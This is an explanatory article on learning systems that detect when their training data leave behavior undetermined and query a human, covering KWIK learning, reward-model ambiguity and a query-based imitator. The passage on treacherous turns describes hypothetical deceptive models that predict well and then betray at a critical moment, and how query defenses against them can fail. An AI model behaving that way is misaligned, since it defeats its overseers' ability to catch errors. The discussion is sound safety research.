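# Learning systems that report when their supervision is too thin to trust

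## What it means for training data to leave a behavior undetermined

Machine-learning systems learn what people want from supervision, such as labels on examples, demonstrations of a task, judgments about which of two answers is better, and written instructions. This supervision is finite and usually fits more than one rule. When two rules fit all of it but give different answers on a new case, the supervision leaves the behavior on that case underdetermined. The learner cannot determine from the training data which rule its supervisor intended, though the supervisor could often clarify this with a short answer. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have therefore looked for ways to make a learner detect such cases and report them before acting on a guess.

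In the parable usually used to illustrate this, an army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network does very well. Then someone notices that the photos show every Soviet tank in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and that the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

This almost certainly never happened. Gwern Branwen, who collected decades of retellings for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they contradict each other on nearly every detail, including the decade, the kind of tank and the weather, and that the citations run out at a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The likely seed is a remark that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled making at a talk in the 1960s, when he suggested that a tank-detecting network might only have learned brightness. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right.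 As a thought experiment the story still works well, because one can make the numbers exact. Suppose the training set has 200 photographs, spread like this:

| Photograph | Number in training | "Tank type" rule gives | "Brightness" rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | 100 | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloud | 100 | American | American |
| Soviet tank, cloud | 0 | Soviet | American |
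| American tank, sun | 0 | American | Soviet |

Both rules score 200 out of 200. They would also score perfectly on any more photographs from the same shoot, so testing on held-out examples, the standard check on a classifier, cannot distinguish them either. Their answers differ only in the two rows with no training examples.

This problem occurs in real datasets too. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, but then do badly on untreated patients, who matter most.

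### Two kinds of doubt behind one number

A learner that finds both tank rules equally plausible is shown a Soviet tank under cloud. One rule gives "Soviet" with certainty and the other gives "American" with certainty, so the learner's probability for "Soviet" is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 for a photograph taken through so much dust that expert annotators could do no better than chance.

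The remedies are different. If the supervisor labels the clouded tank "Soviet", that rules out the brightness rule, and the learner can sort every later clear photograph without help. One more label on the dusty picture changes nothing, because the next annotator is still equally likely to give either label.

Statisticians call the doubt about the clouded tank epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and the right information would remove it. The doubt about the dusty tank is aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, because it comes from noise or real variation in the outcome. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but could find it in a dictionary.

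The standard bookkeeping splits total doubt into these two parts. Write Y for the label in question, D for the training data and J for the rule the supervisor has in mind. Then

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

where H is entropy, a measure of doubt in bits (a fair coin flip carries one bit), and I is mutual information, the amount by which learning J would reduce the doubt about Y. The middle term is the doubt that would remain even if somebody revealed the rule, which makes it the aleatoric part. The last term is epistemic. For the clouded tank the sum reads 1 = 0 + 1, and for the dusty one 1 = 1 + 0.

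The split depends on what the learner could in principle observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like chance until somebody knows the full physical state of the coin. Likewise, a camera that sees through dust would let the annotators see what they now have to guess. The split is therefore sharp only within a chosen model of the problem.

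More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although it is often defined as the part that more data removes. In the tank example, another million photographs from the same shoot would leave the doubt about a clouded Soviet tank at exactly one bit, while a single photograph from outside that shoot would bring it to zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for a simpler problem with the same structure. It also shows that if a small fraction of the training cases break the pattern, the learner needs on the order of one divided by that fraction cases before the doubt starts to fall. If one tank photograph in 10,000 shows the "wrong" weather, for example, a set of 200 has about a 98 percent chance of containing none. Young's practical point is that "collect more data" and "collect different data" are separate pieces of advice, and a system that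 outputs one number for epistemic uncertainty does not distinguish between them. When training data leave a behavior undetermined, the learner nearly always needs different data.

Low confidence alone therefore doesn't show that the training data left the behavior undetermined, because dust produces it too. High confidence doesn't show that the data settled the behavior either, because ordinary training does not produce the idealized learner that keeps two rules in play. As Lee and colleagues describe, standard training tends to settle on whichever rule uses the most salient features, and training several networks does not fix this, since each leans toward the same simple functions. Brightness is a very simple feature, so a network trained on the 200 photographs may well label a clouded Soviet tank "American" with 99 percent confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples of an image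 classifier being confidently wrong, with 83 percent on "typewriter keyboard" for one picture and 88 percent on "stone wall" for another. Such percentages reflect the rule the network ended up with, not how many other rules would have fitted the data equally well.

### The gap in demonstrations, preferences and instructions

Demonstrations can leave a behavior undetermined, just as labels can, because the learner sees actions and has to infer the goal behind them. Suppose a household robot watches someone carry dirty cups from the table to the sink every evening. The goal could be to clear the table or to get dirty cups to the sink, and either would explain every action. If a clean cup is on the table one evening, the two goals require different behavior.

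Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from demonstrated behavior. When the behavior fits more than one reward function, researchers in the field call the problem partial identifiability. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the true reward R* produces data f(R*), and a learner settles on some reward R that would have produced the same data, so that f(R) = f(R*). The data cannot distinguish between the rewards that meet this condition. The analysis describes the limit of infinite data, so watching the same person for longer does not narrow them down.

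Gaps in what the training data determine don't always matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same results in the intended use. Preference data provide clear examples of both harmless and harmful ambiguity.

Developers of language models commonly collect judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores how good an answer is. In the usual setup, the predicted probability that people prefer answer B to answer A on a given prompt is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. If B scores 3 and A scores 1, the model predicts that people choose B about 88 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. The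 judgments therefore can't determine whether the scores should be 3 and 1 or 13 and 11, but the choice between A and B is the same either way.

This harmless ambiguity can still make the harmful kind harder to detect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that if several reward models each add a different constant to their scores for a prompt, the median or minimum of those scores is meaningless, and they adjust the training objective to fix the constant. Without this adjustment, a detector that compared raw scores would report disagreement between models that rank every pair of answers identically. A detector has to compare the choices that the candidate rules lead to.

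The harmful kind appears in the same experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each of them five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The accuracies of the 25 on held-out preference data had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those picks were presumably near-ties, where the difference matters little. Near-ties cannot explain all the disagreement, though, because models from other pretraining runs also gave a reward model's top-scoring answers markedly lower scores than that model did.

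*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from two different open-weight language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The annotators' judgments had not determined which answer should score highest, so the result depended on the starting model.

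Instructions usually leave some behavior undetermined too, even though they let a person state the rule directly. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy reading about tennis. The user might follow the professional circuit, or might want to fix their own serve. Adding a few sample articles would help show which, but would still leave open whether they want tennis satire.

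### The problem as stated in 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, produced the best-known formulation of the idea that a learner should find such gaps itself and report them to a person. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research problems. The task is to train systems that detect when the training data badly underdetermine the right classification and notify their operators. In the paper's example, the tank story, Taylor and colleagues want a classifier trained on the lopsided photographs to recognize that none shows a Soviet tank under cloud, and to ask about that case.

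They took the name from a section headed simply "Ambiguity Identification" in Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein were worried about teaching a machine human values from labeled outcomes. A training set might label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things displaying happy emotions are good, and a capable system following that rule might build cheerful animatronics. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to find the "dimensions along which the training set gives no information" and ask about them. In this example, it would ask whether the smiling figures need to be actual people.

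The 2016 version adds a condition that accounts for much of the difficulty, "querying the user only when necessary". Without it, a learner could trivially solve the problem by reporting everything its training data leaves undetermined, but any finite training set leaves so much undetermined that the reports would be useless. The tank photographs, for example, do not settle whether the tilt of the camera matters, or the hour, or the number of birds in the frame, and people would soon stop reading reports about each of these. Soares and Fallenstein saw this problem too. People plainly care more about whether the human-shaped things are human than about whether there is a breeze, and they hoped an intelligent system could use some of its intelligence to tell such questions apart. But to know which gaps are worth a question, the system already needs a rough idea of what its supervisors care about,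 which is what it is supposed to be learning.

In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gave the example of a classifier that is trained only on house cats and dogs and then shown a wild cat. She wanted it to output "This is ambiguous". She thought this would be useful partly for later training, because once people know along which dimension the data were uninformative, they can supply examples that vary along it.

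### What a report can trigger, and how to judge one

A learner's report that its supervision is too thin is useful only if it leads to some action. The learner may send a query, which takes a person's time and assumes that the person is available and knows the answer. It may abstain and leave the case undecided, or defer the decision to a human or another system. When waiting is dangerous, it may fall back on a cautious default, an action that is tolerable under every rule that still fits the training data. A system aiming a weapon at a tank on a cloudy day, for example, would hold fire. The right response depends more on the setting than on the learner, and a system can combine responses, for instance by holding fire while it waits for a label.

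The natural way to judge the report is to count two kinds of failure. A missed error is a wrong action that the learner took without warning. A needless query is a question that the data already settled, or whose answer would not have changed what the learner did. Either count is easy to bring to zero by ignoring the other. Suppose 1,000 new tank photographs arrive, 950 in the familiar combinations and 50 in the missing ones, and the supervisor meant tank type. A network that follows brightness and never asks makes 50 errors and sends no queries. A learner that asks about every photograph makes no errors and sends 1,000 queries, 999 of them needless. A learner that keeps both rules and asks when they disagree makes no errors and sends one query, because the first label it receives eliminates the brightness rule.

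That last learner had a lot of help, since it was given exactly two candidate rules and one of them was right. On harder problems, reducing one of the two failures tends to increase the other, and how much each one matters depends on the use. Li and colleagues express this tradeoff as a weighted sum of the effort a user puts into specifying the task and the mismatch between the model's choices and the user's own. The weights for a news feed and for an X-ray reader would be very different. In practice, operators also see every needless query, while a missed error stays hidden until someone finds the damage.

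Calibration is the third measure. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives at 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibration is useful, but it cannot replace the two counts. Suppose the brightness network states 99 percent confidence in every answer. On held-back photographs from the original shoot it is always right, which makes it slightly underconfident. On the 1,000 new photographs it is right 95 percent of the time, a four-point gap that many engineers would accept, yet it is wrong about every clouded Soviet tank. Young shows that calibration tests also cannot distinguish a predictor that gives 0.5 wherever the rules disagree from one that gives 0.5 for a true coin flip, since both pass every test.

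Some methods produce a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one about 95 percent of the time. That average can be good enough for some uses, but Taylor and colleagues judged it insufficient where even a single error could be highly undesirable. They wanted a system that, after some initial period, makes no significant mistakes.

There are four main proposals for getting a learner to report, in a usable way, that its training data leaves a behavior undetermined. The first has the learner act only when every plausible hypothesis agrees, and output "I don't know" otherwise. The second has it ask when a case lies beyond its data. The third estimates a large model's uncertainty and uses the estimate to choose questions. The fourth trains the model directly to say what it has not been told. Critics respond that a learner cannot flag a distinction it cannot represent,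 and that a system may competently pursue the wrong goal without warning.

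## The view that a learner should act only when every plausible hypothesis agrees

The learner that did best on the tank photographs kept two rules and asked for a label when they disagreed. Researchers have studied the same strategy with much longer lists of rules. Each rule is a hypothesis about what the supervisor wants, and the hypotheses that fit all the data so far make up the version space. If every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer on a new case, the learner can give that answer without knowing which hypothesis is right, but otherwise it should ask for a label.

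### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

The idea began as a way to reduce the number of labels a learner needs. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases the supervisor labels. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by committee*, trained a committee of learners on the same data and had it request a label for the case its members disagreed on most.

One of Seung and colleagues' two test problems was the high-low game, in which the learner must find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. Each label tells the learner whether a number is above or below the threshold. If the labels so far place it between 0.4 and 0.6, every committee member that fits the data puts it somewhere in that interval. The members agree about 0.2 and 0.9 and split most evenly on 0.5. A label for 0.5 halves the interval, and ten such labels shrink it about a thousandfold. Numbers picked at random would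 mostly land where the answer is already known, so the same precision would take on the order of a thousand labels. Seung and colleagues found that the error fell exponentially with the number of queries, both in this game and for a simple neural network learning to copy another. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved the same for a committee of two that filters a random stream of cases, as long as each query yields at least some fixed amount of information.

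The set of cases on which plausible hypotheses disagree doesn't shrink this quickly in every problem. The usual measure of how well it shrinks is the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, according to Taylor and colleagues. It is based on the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of cases. The fraction of cases on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest value this ratio reaches for any r.

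In the threshold game, hypotheses within r of the truth disagree only in a band of width 2r, so the coefficient is 2. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 equally common cases and that each hypothesis marks exactly one of them as positive. Any two hypotheses differ on only two cases, so r = 0.002. But each case is marked positive by some hypothesis, so the disagreement covers all 1,000 cases and the coefficient is 1/0.002 = 500. The region worth asking about shrinks as the learner gets closer to the truth if the coefficient is low, but the learner has to keep asking nearly everywhere if it is high. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that active learning improves little or not at all on labeling randomly drawn cases for some problems, and that the popular algorithms whose analysis uses the coefficient are inefficient on some inputs.

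Active learning of this sort usually assumes that later cases will resemble the ones the learner could choose from. If those are only the original photographs, a committee that contains both tank rules never disagrees, so the learner never requests a label unless it can generate a picture of a missing combination. Taylor and colleagues describe a harder version, in which the Soviets find out about the system and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Using the classifier then changes the cases it receives, so a guarantee about average error on the old photographs no longer applies.

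### The "Knows What It Knows" framework

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the assumption about where cases come from. Their framework, usually shortened to KWIK, is a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a set H of hypotheses, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The adversary secretly picks the true rule h* from H, and then the following steps repeat:

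1. The adversary picks a case x, in any way it likes, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the true value h*(x). A single miss makes the entire run a failure.
4. After a ⊥, the learner observes the true value, or a noisy version of it.

The learner must meet two conditions. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of times it outputs ⊥ in a run of any length must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The second condition excludes a learner that always outputs ⊥. Because the adversary picks the cases, the guarantee holds however the Soviets disguise their tanks, as long as the true rule is in H.

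The simplest general method is the enumeration algorithm, which works when H is finite and the observations contain no noise. The learner starts with all of H as its version space. For each new case, it computes every remaining hypothesis's prediction. If the predictions all agree, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, receives the true label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

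This algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. It outputs ⊥ only when two remaining hypotheses disagree about x. They cannot both match the label, so the label removes at least one hypothesis. The version space starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps the true rule h*, which matches every label, so this can happen at most |H| − 1 times. Every prediction is correct because the learner predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses, including h*, agree.

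With two tank rules, the learner needs at most one query. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible crowds, and a learner that memorized outcomes might have to ask about every one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm asks at most 379 times.

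An infinite set of hypotheses can also be manageable if it has enough structure. Suppose an agent wants the cheapest route through a network. Each edge carries three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with three fixed weights that the agent doesn't know. On its first trip the agent learns that an edge marked [1,1,1] costs 3 and that one marked [1,0,0] costs 1. What would [0,1,1] cost? Since

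[0,1,1] = [1,1,1] − [1,0,0],

its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. The agent has never crossed such an edge and still knows the price exactly. No combination of the two observed edges gives [0,0,1], though. Weights of (1,2,0), (1,1,1) and (1,0,2) all fit the data, and they price that edge at 0, 1 and 2. The right output is ⊥.

An ordinary regression would pick one set of weights that fits the observations, and (1,1,1) is a natural choice. In the example, the true weights are (1,2,0). The agent's first route costs 13, and a route through the unknown edges costs 12, but the fitted weights predict 14. The agent would therefore keep taking its first route and never collect the observation that would correct the weights. The KWIK learner instead outputs ⊥ when its observations don't determine an edge's cost. Each ⊥ leads to an observation in a direction that the earlier ones didn't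 cover, so if d numbers describe each edge, the learner outputs ⊥ at most d times.

Noise increases the number of times the learner must use ⊥. To learn the chance that a coin lands heads to within ε, Li, Littman and Walsh need (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) uses of ⊥, or 185 flips for an accuracy of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. For noisy edge costs, the bound rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴. If a fresh annotator guessed each time at the dusty tank photograph from earlier, the coin-learning method would ask 185 times, settle near 50 percent and stop. The framework thus separates the two kinds of doubt by treating the aleatoric part as one more quantity to learn.

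### The price of never guessing

Some rules that are easy to learn with a few mistakes are impractical to learn without any. Conjunctions, which are rules of the form "positive if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present", are one example. With n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses "negative" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh show that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries, or about a million for 40 features.

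*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) illustrates the reason with rules that mark a single case as positive. Until the positive case appears, any unseen case might be the one, so a learner that requires agreement has to output ⊥ on each of them, up to 2^n − 1 times, while a learner that always guesses "negative" is wrong exactly once.

They then worked out how much a small allowance of mistakes buys. Suppose the learner may make one. When the hypotheses split over a case, it counts the smaller camp. If that camp has at least √|H| members, the learner outputs ⊥, and the label removes at least that many hypotheses. If the camp is smaller, the learner goes with the majority. Should the majority be wrong, only the small camp survives, and the learner can finish by plain enumeration. This takes at most 2√|H| queries, and adjusting the cutoff along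 the way brings the number down to about √(2|H|). With k mistakes the bound is (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, the guarantees come out as follows:

| Mistakes allowed | Queries needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | about 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row the learner simply follows the majority, since each mistake at least halves the version space.

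Accepting some mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions works well for a spam filter, but not for a system that a single mistake could destroy. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which an error carries an infinite penalty and abstaining a finite one, and most applications are far less extreme. The trade also requires the learner to see the right answer after every prediction, including the wrong ones, whereas in the original KWIK protocol it sees the answer only after it outputs ⊥.

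Computation is a separate obstacle. The enumeration algorithm consults every remaining hypothesis on every case, and a realistic H is far too large for that. Sayedi and colleagues found fast versions for two simple families of rules. *Reliable prediction*, a short online note that considers KWIK as a tool for alignment, relaxes the test by letting the learner answer when the experts with good records agree to within ε. But the note concedes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything richer than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors, and a neural network is much richer than either.

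### When the true rule is missing from the list

All of these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If it isn't, unanimous agreement no longer implies a correct answer.

Suppose the tank learner has two rules, tank type and brightness, but the supervisor cares about who is driving. A captured Soviet tank with an American crew appears in bright sun. Both rules give "Soviet", so the learner wrongly answers "Soviet" instead of ⊥. Labels only follow a ⊥, so it receives none that would reveal the mistake. Once a Soviet tank with a Soviet crew appears under cloud and eliminates the brightness rule, only one hypothesis remains and the learner never outputs ⊥ again.

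Li, Littman and Walsh's definition of KWIK requires the limit on the number of ⊥s to hold even when h* lies outside H, though the predictions need not be accurate in that case. The enumeration algorithm can detect that h* is outside H only if a label contradicts every hypothesis it has left.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption by letting the best hypothesis be off by some amount. Their version keeps KWIK's main use in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment by acting in it. An efficient learner in the new sense still gives an efficient agent. But learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues report that with linear hypotheses in d dimensions, the number of labels may grow exponentially with d, whereas d labels were enough in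 the exact, noise-free case.

In the edge-cost example, suppose each true cost may differ from the weighted sum by up to 0.1. The observed costs of 3 and 1 then put the weighted sum for [0,1,1] anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, and the actual cost anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3. Every further step of inference adds more uncertainty. The learner also can't discard a set of weights for missing an observation by 0.05, so it eliminates candidates more slowly.

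Another way to weaken the assumption is to accept a weaker guarantee. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) built a classifier that learns from a fixed batch of examples, abstains on some inputs, and on the rest matches the best hypothesis in its class with high probability. This is useful when the best available hypothesis is good, but in the captured-tank case the classifier would reproduce the wrong answer.

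More recent theory allows deliberately incomplete hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) deals with environments in which an action leads to a set of possible probability distributions, and an adversary may choose among them. A hypothesis of this form can describe the parts of the world the learner can model and leave the rest open, so it needn't be right about everything. However, a bound on regret, the total shortfall against some benchmark, doesn't rule out a single terrible step.

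### An imitator that queries with its leftover probability

People are not deterministic, so a learner that imitates a person can't rule out a hypothesis just because the person did something unlikely under it. Bayesian updating is the natural replacement for elimination. It gives every hypothesis a weight and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, showed that Bayesian prediction can satisfy the KWIK conditions, with bounds as good as any then known. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied Bayesian prediction to a system that acts.

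Their setting is more demanding than that of earlier theory on imitation, which let the learner practice in episodes that restart, the way a driver might get a new car after every crash. Here nothing restarts, and the behavior of both the environment and the human demonstrator may depend on the entire history. At each step the imitator either picks an action itself or queries the demonstrator, who then picks one.

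The imitator starts with a list of demonstrator models and a prior weight for each. Each model assigns a probability to every action in every situation. After each query, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's actual choice, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It ranks the models from highest weight to lowest and puts a model in the trusted set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the trusted set contains the first three models but not the fourth, which has only 0.01 of the combined weight.

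The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any trusted model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator makes a query with the remaining probability.

Suppose there are two actions and two trusted models, one giving the actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.4). The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it takes the first with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and queries with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both models had given (0.6, 0.4), the imitator would still be uncertain about what the demonstrator would do next, but it would never query because the models would agree, as in the KWIK coin example.

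Taking the minimum limits how much the imitator can distort the demonstrator's behavior. Let p be the demonstrator's true probability of some action and q the probability of a query. If the trusted set includes the true model, the imitator picks the action by itself with probability at most p, because the minimum can't exceed the true model's value. Queries add q × p, so the total is at most p(1 + q). In the example, if the second model is the true one, the first action happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, which equals the bound of 1.3 × 0.6. An action that the demonstrator would never take has p = 0, so its total probability is also zero.

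Cohen and colleagues turn this into theorems. They assume realizability, so the true model has some prior weight w greater than zero. Write |A| for the number of actions and q_t for the query probability at step t. The first theorem limits querying:

E[Σ q_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Since the sum of the cubes has a finite expectation, the query probability has to fall toward zero. The imitator may still query forever, but less and less often. For instance, a query probability of 1/√t would keep the sum finite and produce about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps.

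By the second theorem, the true model stays in the trusted set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that is 99.9 percent. The other results depend on the true model staying in the set. When it does, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. If the world also responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, the gap between the imitator's history and the one the demonstrator would have produced grows no faster than t^(2/3), where t is time. The last theorem, which concerns disasters, bounds an event's probability under the imitator. For any fixed number of steps, this bound falls as the event's probability under the demonstrator falls, and both go to zero together.

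That ceiling falls extremely slowly, which matters when interpreting the toy experiment. In it, a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and for each client the employee says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits once the recommendations look clearly wrong, meaning that some other set of probabilities explains them more than 100 times better. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator with 20 random seeds for 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps each. The imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever quit.

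Clients appear in only three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked about roughly 4 percent of the requests. It was still cautious at step 1,000 of one run, when the trusted models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to a particular recommendation for the second client and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

The experiment used fewer than 500 queries, far below the first theorem's bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this setup with equal prior weights on all the models. The bound on the probability of a disaster is below 100 percent only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in 10^(10¹⁹) runs. The theorems therefore establish that an imitator of this kind can exist without restarts, but they give almost no information about how safe a particular one would be after a realistic number of steps. The experiment is more encouraging, but it guaranteed realizability by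 construction and used only half a million models, which is a tiny number.

### False models that agree until it matters

Michael Cohen presented the work to AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is the worry that training may select a model with aims of its own, which predicts well for as long as that keeps it selected and then makes a harmful prediction at a critical moment. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. The imitator's defense is that its trusted set also contains the true model. If a treacherous model assigns a high probability to something the demonstrator would never do, the true model assigns it zero, so the minimum across the set is zero.

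Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a case in which this defense requires far too many queries. There are N hypotheses about a deterministic human, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer. On each of the others, all but one of the false hypotheses give the right answer, and the remaining one implies that this answer would be catastrophic. With N = 1,000, the learner faces a split of roughly 999 to 1 every time and can't tell whether the lone dissenter is mistaken or is the only correct hypothesis. It has to ask on every decision, so the number of queries grows in inverse proportion to the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano guessed that for a model of a real person this weight is below 2^(−10¹⁴).

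Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought real learning would differ from this case, at least early on. He argued that most models with more prior weight than the true one would get ordinary observations wrong, so each observation would remove a large share of them. If half the total weight disappears at every step, the true model's share grows from one in a million to nearly 1 after about 20 steps. The difficult part begins only when all the remaining rivals are treacherous, meaning that they can predict correctly but deliberately don't. From then on, the outcome depends on how much weight the treacherous models have relative to the true one.

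Cohen and Christiano disagreed about that ratio, and their exchange didn't settle it. In a prior that favors short programs, each extra bit of length halves a model's weight. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the intended model, at perhaps a trillion bits, needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, which would put the ratio at 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer. It has to compute the right answer and also decide when to betray, so the part that computes the right answer should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than its own subroutine, since a short program may generate a long one and then run it. That seems right about programs, and it means Cohen's argument can't be a proof. It is unknown how often learned models would have this form.

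The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy showed that the main concern is the ratio of the malign hypotheses' prior weight to the true one's, at least for deterministic humans and two possible actions. Let m be an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses and w a lower limit on that of the true one. The learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each action. It acts if one side leads by more than m, since that lead would remain without the malign hypotheses, or if the other side has nothing left. Otherwise it asks the human. While the surviving weight is much larger than m, the learner asks only when the sides are nearly tied, so each question removes about half of that weight. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight w or more. The total is roughly log(1/m) + m/w questions. If m is 0.01 and w is 0.001, that is around 17.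 If m/w is 2¹⁰⁰, the learner in practice never stops asking.

The threshold α raises a related problem. Koen Holtman, another commenter, imagined 10¹⁰ equally weighted models that all behave perfectly until the same moment. With α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 of them fit in the trusted set. The true model is almost certainly not among those, and when the moment comes, the trusted models all make the same wrong prediction. With α = 10⁻¹¹, every model fits, the true one disagrees with the others, and the imitator makes a query. Safety thus requires an α below the true model's prior weight, which nobody knows in advance. Setting α very low permits many more queries, because the limit on querying grows with the cube of 1/α.

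These results may not carry over to neural networks. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the paper had assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection once it was clear that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. He still doubted that real training works this way, because it searches locally and returns one network that fits, while the guarantee depends on keeping many models so that the true one is among those that must agree before the learner acts. Christiano likewise expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting a large trusted set would multiply the computation needed for every decision.

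Kosoy suggested approximating the set by training several networks from different random starts. Hubinger doubted that this would help much, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and Vlad Mikulik raised the same concern about correlated errors. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of networks might share its errors, and limited his claim to idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since argued, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that the underlying danger is smaller than many of their critics think. They rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including the one about deceptive models. If they are right, an imitator needs less protection from treacherous hypotheses. It would still need some other way to handle the captured tank, where no hypothesis is malign but the right one is absent.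 Cohen and colleagues list realizability among the main weaknesses of their results, and write that it is realistically infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that an imitator would still keep a bad event unlikely if its best approximation of the demonstrator does, but they have not proved it.

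## The view that a learner should ask when a case lies beyond its data

A learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree will not ask when they all make the same mistake, as with the captured tank. It can instead compare each new case with the cases its supervisor has already settled, and ask when none of them is close enough. This comparison does not require a list of candidate rules or rely on a network's confidence, which may be 99 percent even when the network misidentifies the tank. It does require a measure of closeness, and choosing that measure is most of the difficulty.

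### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

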